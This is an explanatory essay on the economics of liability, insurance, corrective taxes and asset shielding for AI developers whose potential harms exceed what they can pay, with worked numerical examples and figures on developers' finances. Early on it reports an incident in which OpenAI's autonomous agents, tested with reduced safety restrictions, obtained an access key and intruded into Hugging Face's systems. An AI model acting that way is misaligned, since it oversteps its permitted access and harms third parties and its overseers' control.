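# When AI developers cannot pay for the harm they cause: liability, insurance, bonds and advance levies

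## How liability, insurance and corrective taxes are meant to prevent harm

Because a court can make a firm pay when it injures someone, the firm has a reason to be careful, but only as far as it has money to lose. Economists call a person or firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. They have studied the problem since the 1980s, often with small defendants in mind. In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2005) mentions a person of small means who could start a devastating fire, and a small firm whose product could kill many people. The leading developers of advanced AI are large and wealthy, but their systems might one day do more damage than even a very rich company could pay for. Possible remedies include charging developers in advance for the risk they create, raising damages after incidents that came close to something worse,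 and requiring developers to insure themselves or put money aside. These remedies are all repairs to a standard theory of how the law prevents accidents, and are hard to understand without it.

### A harm to a stranger

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running two models, one of them unreleased, in a test environment with reduced safety restrictions when one agent obtained an access key and moved deeper into Hugging Face's network (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers to check what its models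 had done there and whether they had affected anyone else.

Hugging Face had not built these models or taken part in the test, but it still had to contain the breach and work through a record of more than 17,000 actions. Economists call this an external harm, or externality, because it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. OpenAI would have had to spend time and money to seal the test better, while much of the benefit would have gone to companies like Hugging Face. A developer will tend to spend too little on precautions unless something makes it take such benefits to others into account.

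Tort law determines when a victim may recover losses from whoever caused them. The payment is called damages, or compensatory damages when it equals the harm done. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell notes that negligence is much more common, and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. An AI developer would therefore normally expect to face a negligence claim, unless a court or legislature decided that building advanced AI is also especially dangerous.

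### How much care is enough

Economists use a simple model to work out how much a firm ought to spend on preventing accidents and how much it will spend under a given rule. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) uses x for the money the firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and D for the size of the harm. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

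Multiplying the harm by its probability gives the expected harm, p(x)D. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), a 10% chance of owing $100,000 has an expected value of $10,000, which is the average amount someone would pay each time if they took that risk repeatedly. One assumption of the basic model is that firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they consider this risk exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10,000.

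Society as a whole bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)D.

At that level,

1 + p′(x)D = 0,

where p′(x), a negative number, is the change in probability that one more dollar of care brings about. The 1 is the cost of that dollar, and −p′(x)D is the expected harm it prevents. While the dollar prevents more than a dollar's worth of expected harm it is worth spending, and the firm should stop when the two are equal.

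Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident costing outsiders $100 billion. Without precautions, the probability of the accident is 10%. Spending on precautions lowers it to p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), where x is the spending in hundreds of millions of dollars, so spending $100 million lowers the probability to 5% and spending $900 million lowers it to 1%. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real danger.

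| Spending on care | Probability of the accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $400 million | 2% | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $900 million | 1% | $1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $1.9 billion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

The total is lowest at $900 million of spending on care. Raising spending to $1.9 billion would halve the risk again, but society would be spending another $1 billion to avoid $500 million of expected harm. The best level of care therefore leaves some chance of disaster, which people new to the model often find uncomfortable.

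A developer that never has to pay for accidents will spend nothing on precautions, because they cost it money and the benefit goes to others. Under strict liability it owes D whenever the accident happens, so its own expected costs are x + p(x)D. This equals the total cost to society, which is the sum to be minimised, so a developer that always pays in full will choose to spend $900 million out of self-interest. The court only has to measure the harm after the accident, and does not need to know the accident's probability or the price of precautions.

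Liability leads a firm to take the right amount of care only if damages equal the harm. Lower damages lead it to take too little care, while higher damages lead it to take too much and may make it give up activities that were worth having. Shavell therefore regards punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually for especially bad conduct, as harmful in general, except when injurers often escape liability. If courts hold a firm liable in only half the cases where they should, doubling the damages makes its expected payment equal the expected harm. In the invented case, the award would be $200 billion.

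### Negligence, and how much a firm does

A negligence rule can also lead a developer to spend the same $900 million, if a court sets reasonable care at exactly that level. A developer that spends $900 million owes nothing if the accident happens, so its total cost is $900 million. One that spends less is liable, and its total cost, including expected damages, is at least about $1.9 billion, so it will choose to meet the standard. But under this rule the court has to work out the best level of care, which requires knowing p(x), and also find out what the developer actually did.

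Some precautions are hard for courts to observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror; an AI developer's equivalent might be how attentively staff read test logs. A negligence standard cannot easily cover these precautions, but strict liability does, because the firm pays for the accident whatever the court can discover about its causes.

The two rules also differ in their effect on activity level, meaning how much of something a firm does, rather than how carefully it does it. Suppose the developer could release a second model with the same risks and earn $1.5 billion from it before paying for care. Under strict liability, the release would cost the developer $1.9 billion in care and expected damages, so it would not go ahead. Under negligence, it would pay only the $900 million for care, so it would release the model and expect a $600 million profit, while outsiders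 bore $1 billion in expected harm. Society would be $400 million worse off even though nobody had been careless. In general, a firm under strict liability expands until the benefit of one more release equals x + p(x)D, while a firm under negligence expands until that benefit equals x. This difference matters most for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

Strict liability can weaken victims' incentive to take precautions. A company that stores access keys, for example, has less reason to guard them well if someone else always pays for its losses. Courts can partly correct this by refusing damages to victims who were careless themselves, a defence called contributory negligence. Both sides then have a reason to take care, but victims who meet the standard still have no reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell concludes that strict liability is the better rule where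 controlling the injurer's activity level is more important than controlling the victim's.

### Insurance

Few real firms are risk-neutral about a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Most would rather buy liability insurance, in which an insurer collects a fixed premium and pays the damages. Leaving aside costs and profit, a fair premium equals the damages the insurer expects to pay.

A fully insured developer still has a financial reason to be careful if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Such an insurer will charge $2 billion to a developer that spends $400 million on care and $1 billion to one that spends $900 million. Adding the premium to the spending on care gives the same totals as the last column of the table, so the developer still chooses to spend $900 million.

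If the insurer cannot observe care, it faces moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. A developer with full cover at a flat premium would spend nothing on precautions. The probability of harm would return to 10%, and an insurer that expected this would have to charge $10 billion. Both sides can do better with partial cover, though the result is still worse than the ideal. If the policy leaves $25 billion of the loss with the developer, the developer will spend $400 million on care, and the fair premium for the other $75 billion drops to $1.5 billion.

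Governments have sometimes restricted liability insurance out of concern that it weakens the incentive to prevent harm. The Soviet Union banned it, and some American jurisdictions still forbid insurance against punitive damages. Shavell argues that these restrictions do no good as long as injurers pay for all the harm they cause, because victims are fully compensated either way and firms can judge how much cover they want. His argument does not apply to firms that cannot pay.

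### Paying before the harm

The state could also charge the firm for the risk itself, without a lawsuit. This charge, called a corrective tax, equals the expected harm and is due whether or not any harm occurs. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after A. C. Pigou, who developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare*.

In the invented case the tax bill would be p(x)D: $10 billion for a developer that takes no precautions, $2 billion for one that spends $400 million on them and $1 billion for one that spends $900 million. The developer minimises x + p(x)D, as it did under strict liability, so it makes the same choice. It will also make the same decision about the second model, because each release brings its own tax bill. For a risk-neutral firm that can always pay, a certain bill of $1 billion now is equivalent to a 1% chance of owing $100 billion later. So in the ideal case the developer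 takes the same precautions whether it pays before the harm or after it. Victims, however, receive the damages but not the tax, unless the state passes the money on.

The equivalence holds only if the tax bill falls when the developer takes more care. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, examined a tax that depends only on how much of an activity a firm does, because precautions are often expensive to verify or are taken after the tax is set. For example, an oil company might pay the same tax per barrel shipped however much it spends on training its crews. The firm then takes no precautions, since they would not reduce its tax. In the invented case, the right tax would be $10 billion per release, which is the expected harm without care. The developer would then release only the most valuable models, and would do so without taking care.

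For this reason Shavell conjectured that taxes may suit air and water pollution, where a tonne from one firm does about as much harm as a tonne from another and victims struggle to prove whose pollution harmed them. He thought liability might work better for most accidents, such as oil spills and crane collapses. AI development looks more like these accidents, because developers differ in their precautions and many of those precautions are hard to check from outside. But Shavell's model excludes firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and he remarked that inability to pay is a less serious problem for a tax than for liability.

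### What the ideal case takes for granted

Strict liability prevents harm only if somebody sues. After the July break-in, Jacobs reported, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full disclosure and $100 million worth of computing power instead of going to court. The lawsuit that followed in September came from a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly gaining unauthorised access to computers (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An injunction may well change how a developer behaves, but it works as a private form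 of regulation and puts no price on the harm.

Victims may also choose not to sue because a claim can cost more to bring than it would recover. Some estimates that Shavell cites put the liability system's administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Some harms could be so large that no one would be left to bring a claim. If victims sue only half the time, the firm's expected payment is half the expected harm, so it takes less care.

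A victim who does sue has to prove who caused the harm. That was fairly easy in July, once OpenAI had acknowledged its models' part. Lotz notes that a 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law does not help a victim who cannot tell which company's model caused the harm. In such cases, courts could make each company that might be responsible pay in proportion to the probability that it was. In theory this gives every firm the right incentive, but the court would have to know those probabilities.

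Nearly everyone involved needs to know the risk. A tax authority needs p(x) and D before any accident happens. A court applying a negligence standard needs p(x) to decide what reasonable care was. Under strict liability, the court does not need p(x), but the developer does, because a firm that misjudges its own risk will choose the wrong precautions even if it expects to pay for every accident. If a type of accident has never happened, none of them has past claims from which to estimate the risk.

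The developer also has to be able to pay. In the invented case, the careful developer would pay $1 billion under a tax, but under strict liability it would have to pay $100 billion after the accident.

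## Why liability stops deterring when harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Suppose the developer facing a possible $100 billion accident is worth only $16 billion. If the accident happens, a court can order it to pay the full $100 billion, but the victims will collect only $16 billion. The most that victims could collect from a firm is its payable value, which includes its assets and its value as a going concern, after lenders and others with prior claims have taken their share, plus any insurance. The developer knows this when it decides how much to spend on precautions, so it plans for a loss of $16 billion.

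### A ceiling on damages

Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes a firm's behaviour. They kept the standard model and put a ceiling on what the firm pays. Under strict liability the firm now minimises

x + p(x) min(D, A),

where A is payable value and min(D, A) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the payable value. If A is at least as large as D, nothing changes. If A is smaller, the firm stops spending on care where

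1 + p′(x)A = 0.

The firm now pays less than the harm it causes, so it stops spending on care too early. In the $100 billion case, a developer worth $16 billion spends $300 million on care instead of the ideal $900 million, and the probability of the accident is 2.5% instead of 1%. A developer worth $1 billion or less spends nothing.

The second equation does not include D, the size of the harm. If the accident would cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the ideal spending on care rises from $900 million to about $3.1 billion, but the developer worth $16 billion still spends $300 million. When victims sue only half the time, the firm's expected payment still grows with the harm, and doubling the damages makes up the shortfall. Doubling the damages has no effect on a firm that already cannot pay the original award. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment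 Proof Injurers*, argue that economists had wrongly treated these two problems as the same.

The ceiling weakens the incentive to make an accident smaller even more than the incentive to make it less likely. For example, an emergency shutdown that would limit the harm to $20 billion instead of $100 billion would save no money for the developer, which would lose $16 billion either way. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) reports that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest found this pattern in a model with separate precautions against the probability and the size of an accident. In their model, a firm under strict liability spent nothing on limiting the size unless its assets were above a high threshold.

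A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes also takes on too many risky projects. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. In the $100 billion case, a developer that pays in full would turn down a release that earns $1.5 billion before the cost of care. The developer worth $16 billion goes ahead, because its care and expected damages total only $700 million, leaving an expected profit of $800 million. Outsiders suffer $2.5 billion in expected harm and can expect the developer to pay for only $400 million of it, so society loses $1.3 billion on average.

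### Why negligence can work better

A firm that cannot pay in full has a stronger reason to take the ideal amount of care under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, the last dollar of required care removes all of its liability, while under strict liability that dollar only makes an accident slightly less likely. Suppose a developer is worth $36 billion. Under strict liability it would spend $500 million on care and expect to pay $600 million in damages, for a total of $1.1 billion. Under negligence it can spend the ideal amount, $900 million, and owe nothing. This saves it $200 million, so it takes the ideal amount of care even though it could never pay for the accident in full.

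This works only above a certain level of wealth, which is $25 billion in the example. A poorer developer finds it cheaper to ignore the standard, accept that it will be liable, and spend as much on precautions as it would under strict liability.

Ganuza and Gomez suggest that courts should set a lower standard of care for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The developer worth $16 billion ignores a standard that requires spending $900 million on care, because ignoring it costs only $700 million in care and expected damages. If the court set the standard just below $700 million, the developer would meet it and spend more than twice as much on care as it does under the $900 million standard.

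| Payable value | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence, $900 million standard | Care under negligence, standard fitted to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million |
| $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| $16 billion | $300 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| $36 billion | $500 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $100 billion | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |

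To fit the standard to the firm, a court would have to know how much the firm can pay and how the probability of an accident falls with care. If the court required slightly too much care, the developer would drop back to $300 million.

The advantage of negligence over strict liability also depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless firm can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. A careless developer then pays only for the extra accidents its carelessness causes. For the developer worth $36 billion, this cuts expected damages from $600 million to $240 million. If it spends $500 million on precautions, as it would under strict liability, its total cost is now $740 million. Meeting the negligence standard would cost $900 million, so the developer no longer does so. Dari-Mattiacci and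 Mangan find that negligence with this defence may be better than strict liability, equal to it or worse, depending on the kind of precaution. After an AI accident, experts may well be unable to tell whether a skipped test would have caught the fault, so the developer's liability could depend heavily on which side has to prove it.

### A $10 trillion catastrophe

Some of the harms people fear from advanced AI are far larger than $100 billion. In another invented case, a developer's system has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe that costs outsiders $10 trillion, and a 2% annual chance of causing a smaller incident that costs them $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve both probabilities. The developer could be large, with a payable value of $500 billion, or small, with a payable value of $2 billion.

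The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion a year, and the smaller incident adds $20 million. By halving both, the safeguard saves society about $5.01 billion a year for a cost of $1 billion. Under strict liability, the developers see much smaller savings:

| Each year | Society | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the catastrophe | $10 billion | $500 million | $2 million |
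| Expected cost of the smaller incident | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $5.01 billion | $260 million | $11 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Both developers reject the safeguard. The large one would lose $740 million a year by adopting it. Its uncovered expected harm, the part that liability does not make it pay for, is $9.5 billion a year, which is the $9.5 trillion it could not pay multiplied by 0.1%. For the small developer, the figure is almost $10 billion.

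Liability still has some effect here. Both developers could pay in full for the $1 billion incident, so they have the right incentive to prevent incidents of that size. The large developer would also adopt the safeguard if it cost less than $260 million a year. But liability doesn't lead it to buy protection costing between $260 million and $5.01 billion a year, even though that protection would benefit society by more than it costs. A developer would need a payable value of $1.98 trillion to find the $1 billion safeguard worthwhile under strict liability.

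A negligence rule would lower that threshold, but not enough to change the large developer's decision. If a court counted the safeguard as reasonable care, the developer could escape all liability by adopting it. However, its expected damages without the safeguard are $520 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it would still rather be negligent. The rule would work for developers worth at least $980 billion, if they could not argue that the catastrophe would have happened even with the safeguard.

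The calculation already counts the large developer's own destruction as a loss of $500 billion, which is everything it has. Reducing the chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points is worth $250 million a year to owners who care only about the average outcome, so they would not spend $1 billion a year on the safeguard. Risk-averse owners would pay more, but they would have to value the protection at nearly four times its average worth before they bought it. Managers may also fear for their careers or not want to hurt people, and Shavell adds that the threat of prison can restrain people who have too little money at stake. The model therefore measures only how much pressure liability adds and does not predict what a particular developer will do.

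Insurance could raise the amount a developer can pay, but a developer that cannot pay for the full harm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if someone with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that this person would never otherwise bear. For the large developer, a fair premium for full cover against the catastrophe would be $10 billion a year, and $9.5 billion of that would protect only the victims. A risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if it is rich enough.

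The ceiling also affects whether a developer runs the system at all. The large developer will run it if it brings in more than $520 million a year, even though the system costs society $6.01 billion a year in care and expected harm with the safeguard in place.

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause may also expand too much. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, describe two opposing effects. A small taxi company that buys another cab adds an asset that people injured by its drivers can claim, which gives it a reason to stay small. A firm with a low risk of a disaster far beyond its means, like the chemical leak at Bhopal, may instead grow too large, because it pays for so little of the risk that growth adds. If a new project doubled the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe, the large developer's expected payments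 would rise by $500 million a year, while expected harm to everyone else would rise by $10 billion.

### When the money for care would be lost anyway

Shavell treated care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which leaves a firm's assets as they were. Many precautions cost money, however, and that money comes out of the funds that victims would later claim. Beard showed in 1990 that this can lead a firm to take more care. In the version that Miceli and Segerson give, a firm that spends x on precautions has only A − x left for damages. When the harm is more than it can pay, it minimises

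x + p(x)(A − x),

and it stops spending where

−p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x).

The left-hand side is the expected payment that another dollar of care prevents. The right-hand side is the expected cost of that dollar to the firm. This is less than one dollar because an accident would take everything the firm has, including any money it saved on precautions, so with probability p(x) the dollar of care costs it nothing. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 20%, a dollar of care costs the firm 80 cents in expectation, and the victims bear the rest. If the firm can pay for nearly all of the harm, this discount can increase care by more than the ceiling on damages reduces it, and the firm will then take more care than is ideal.

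The discount nearly disappears when the accident is very unlikely. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a dollar of care costs the large developer 99.9 cents. Spending $1 billion on the safeguard would leave $1 billion less for victims to claim, but this adds only about $500,000 a year to the developer's $260 million saving. The discount would produce too much care only if a developer had about 99.9% of the $10 trillion left after paying for its precautions. Shavell noticed the effect before Beard published but left it out of his model as unimportant.

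van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object that the firm in Beard's model is behaving foolishly. If it might lose all its money to victims, it should pay out spare cash to its shareholders as dividends as soon as it can. A dollar spent on care is then a dollar less for the shareholders, and the discount is gone. They also note that the discount shrinks if the firm can revise its precautions often, because what counts is the probability of an accident before the next decision. Over a month, the large developer's risk of catastrophe is less than 0.01%. Growing companies often do keep their profits to reinvest, which weakens the objection about dividends, but for rare catastrophes the discount is negligible in any case.

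### Moving assets out of reach

A more serious difficulty is that firms can change their payable value, for example by paying dividends. Under limited liability, shareholders normally risk only the money they have put into a company, so its victims usually cannot recover what it has already paid to shareholders.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how New York taxi owners kept their assets out of accident victims' reach in the 1990s. An owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, a licence to operate a cab, worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, which left little for victims to seize, and split large fleets into companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded $3.2 million to a man permanently disabled in one accident, but he could not collect it and settled for $132,000.

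The method works because a bankrupt firm's secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid before accident victims. Che and Spier describe an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a medallion, earns $200 from it, and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender is paid first, it is sure to recover the medallion, so it charges no interest, and after an accident the victim gets the $200. If the victim is paid first, the lender gets nothing after an accident, so it asks for a repayment of about $333 to cover that risk. The entrepreneur's expected profit is $180 in the first case and $150 in the second, and the $30 difference comes out of the victim's expected compensation.

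If the size of the loan is fixed, putting the lender first improves the entrepreneur's care, because the loan is cheaper and the entrepreneur has $200 to lose in an accident instead of $167. But the entrepreneur could instead borrow the full $500 that the business will be worth, take the extra $200 out, and leave the victim with nothing. Che and Spier therefore propose that secured lenders should be paid before victims only up to a set limit, and after victims for any lending beyond it.

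If the large developer in the $10 trillion case borrows $300 billion against its assets and pays the money to its shareholders, its payable value falls to $200 billion. The safeguard's value to the developer then falls from $260 million to $110 million a year, even though the system is as dangerous as before.

Shipping companies took similar steps when the United States prepared to remove the effective limits on liability for oil spills in 1990. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would carry less oil to the US in their own ships, and some shippers got ready to put each tanker in a separate company. A Texas trader offered, for at least 10 cents a barrel, to own refiners' oil while it was at sea and so bear the liability for it. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The new law can explain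 at most part of that rise, since it came at the end of the period.

### Do small firms move into dangerous work?

If small firms have less to lose, higher liability should push dangerous work towards them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this effect in American industry in their much-cited study, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease long after exposure and then lead to very large damages. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s had increased what firms might owe, and they expected large firms to respond by moving the most dangerous steps of production to separate small companies.

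They used a regression to analyse how often small firms entered industries across the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Their measure of an industry's hazard, according to van 't Veld and colleagues, was how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. After liability rose, small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a markedly higher rate. Che and Spier put the increase in the number of small corporations at 20%.

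The result fits the theory, but the regression shows only where small firms appeared, not why. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger companies and how many were independent. A new subsidiary would be good evidence that a large company was shielding its assets, while an independent firm might have entered for other reasons. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that liability may be a poor way to control industrial hazards, but Hansmann and Kraakman thought it at least as reasonable to question limited liability and make shareholders pay for harm that their company cannot cover.

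van ’t Veld and colleagues offer another explanation, in which no large firm has to break itself up. Small firms can simply undercut large ones, because they expect to pay less for the same risk. In the $10 trillion case, running the system without the safeguard costs the large developer $520 million a year in expected damages and the small developer $22 million. The small developer could charge customers less and still make money. In the simplest version of their model, only the smallest firms survive. That version assumes that large firms are no better at production or at preventing accidents, and the result can change if they are. Large firms might have such an advantage in AI, since training the most advanced models is very expensive.

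Evidence from the oil industry suggests that firms may respond to liability by controlling a danger more closely as well as by getting rid of it. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who argued that higher liability for spills had led oil companies to bring more of their operations in-house, perhaps because they needed to take more care. This is hard to reconcile with the spread of single-ship companies.

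With the slow-acting hazards that Ringleb and Wiggins studied, a firm can also escape liability by closing long before anyone sues. Hansmann and Kraakman note that shareholders of a dissolved company usually remain liable for only three to five years, whereas its products may cause disease decades later. A developer whose AI system did enormous damage in a week would not have time to close first. To avoid paying, it would have to shield its assets beforehand, for instance by having a separate company with few assets run its most dangerous systems.

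## How much AI developers and their insurers could pay

The two invented developers in the $10 trillion case had payable values of $500 billion and $2 billion. Real AI developers vary even more, from start-ups with a few million dollars of revenue to companies with stock market values in the trillions. Most could pay for some accidents, but none could pay for every accident people fear, so it is useful to ask how large a harm each could pay for before running out of money.

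### A test at $20 billion

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether the leading AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion. That is roughly the most that private insurers seem able to cover for one company, not an estimate of how much harm AI might do. The largest property and casualty policies, which cover damage and liability rather than life or health, pay out a few billion dollars each and go to buyers such as airlines and nuclear plant operators. Some companies hold several of these policies, but Trout is confident that no company's total exceeds $20 billion. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

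Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that the largest technology companies could easily pay. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets (what a company owns minus what it owes) and hundreds of billions in yearly revenue. The stock market valued each of them in the low trillions.

Many start-ups could not have paid. Investors valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion and the American start-up Imbue at about $1 billion. Most of such companies' assets are algorithms, a brand and the knowledge of their staff, which are also hard to turn into money for victims. Staff can leave at any time, and California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor.

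Trout was less sure that the biggest start-ups could pay. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, but both were losing money, and he doubted that OpenAI had $20 billion in cash. Either company might raise the money by selling new shares, unless the accident scared investors away. Elon Musk's company xAI had annualised revenue of only $100 million, but Trout thought it was better able to pay, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. However, limited liability would normally prevent xAI's victims from claiming Musk's other wealth.

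Trout concludes that inability to pay is probably not the main reason AI developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He gives more weight to other problems, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. The conclusion surprised him because both he and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil had earlier treated inability to pay as the main problem.

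The thought experiment is weak evidence, though. A company worth $300 billion already has much more than $20 billion to lose, so the standard theory also predicts that holding $20 billion of it in cash would change little. Trout also stopped at the largest sum that private insurers could cover, so his test does not show what would happen if the harm were 50 or 500 times as large.

### What has changed since mid-2025

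Trout's figures for Anthropic went out of date within a year. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. At the end of 2025 it had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so a $20 billion claim would have taken nearly all of it. By the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion, a total based on figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

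In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of $79.4 billion before fees. If the company's other cash stayed at its June level, the sale would leave it with about $211 billion, more than ten times the sum in Trout's test.

These figures vary in reliability. Annual accounts in an American prospectus must be audited, but half-year figures, including the June cash balance, need not be. Anthropic's "run-rate" revenue scales recent business up to a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October, while Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) puts the company's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion.

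OpenAI's finances are harder to assess because outsiders have no public prospectus in which to check its cash and debts. Its June filing for a stock market listing was confidential, as Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026) notes. It does not plan to list before 2027.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised about $75 billion when it listed in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). The listing valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion. Victims of an xAI system might not be able to claim against all of this, because limited liability can protect a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. SpaceX has also agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Leased equipment belongs to the company that leases it out, so victims could not seize it.

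The established technology companies are still much richer than most start-ups, but they are spending heavily. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest share sale ever. The money from a share sale adds to what victims could collect only until the company spends it, and what the company buys may be worth much less in a forced sale.

### Cash, net assets and market value

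At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, seven times its estimated cash. The amount it could pay for an accident might be close to either its cash or its full value, depending on what happened to the business afterwards.

A company can pay immediately from its cash, and a healthy company can usually raise more by borrowing or selling shares. But other creditors may have claims on the same money. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Its total commitments for computing and infrastructure have since reached about $900.9 billion.

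If Anthropic went bankrupt, its cloud providers could claim for the broken contracts. Unsecured creditors generally share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them, and accident victims would usually be unsecured creditors too. Suppose victims were owed $1 trillion, the cloud providers claimed the full $450 billion, and $211 billion remained. The victims would receive about $146 billion and the providers the rest. The providers' claim would be smaller if they rented the unused computers to someone else.

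Net assets take debts into account, but they can be misleading for a fast-growing AI company. Accountants generally leave out future payments for services not yet delivered, which include much of the cloud spending. They also leave out most of the value of models and expertise developed in-house. Reported losses can be misleading too. Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion by June, but $113.2 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, not from money the company had spent.

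Market value includes the profits that investors expect in the future. Victims can in principle collect the value of those profits too, since creditors can take over a bankrupt company and sell it as a working business. But a catastrophe could lower that value, because the developer might lose its customers and staff, and a government might shut down its systems. Market value can also fall fast without an accident. In October, after Anthropic showed investors some of its accounts, some investors cut their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

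Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion causes $1 trillion of harm. If its business is otherwise unaffected, it can pay in full and its shareholders keep $500 billion. If the accident also destroys 80% of the value of the business, $300 billion is left, and victims collect at most 30 cents for every dollar they are owed.

In that second outcome the shareholders lose all $1.5 trillion, although only $300 billion of it goes to victims, so they have a reason beyond liability to prevent the accident. In the $10 trillion case, the safeguard costing $1 billion a year lowered the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. For owners with $1.5 trillion at stake, that reduction is worth $750 million a year, of which only $150 million comes from liability. Trout is therefore right that the usual model misses something by counting only a company's current assets. But these owners would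 still reject the safeguard, because it is worth only $760 million a year to them even after adding the $10 million it saves on smaller incidents.

A developer may also own shares in its competitors, which it could sell to pay for harm. At the offering price, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic was worth about $149 billion and Amazon's about $159 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). But if one of Google's models caused a disaster, investors might expect strict new rules for every AI company, which would lower the price of Alphabet's Anthropic shares just before it had to sell them.

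### What insurers will sell

AI developers have far less than $20 billion of insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), sells a policy that covers up to $50 million of losses from errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A developer would need 400 such policies to cover $20 billion.

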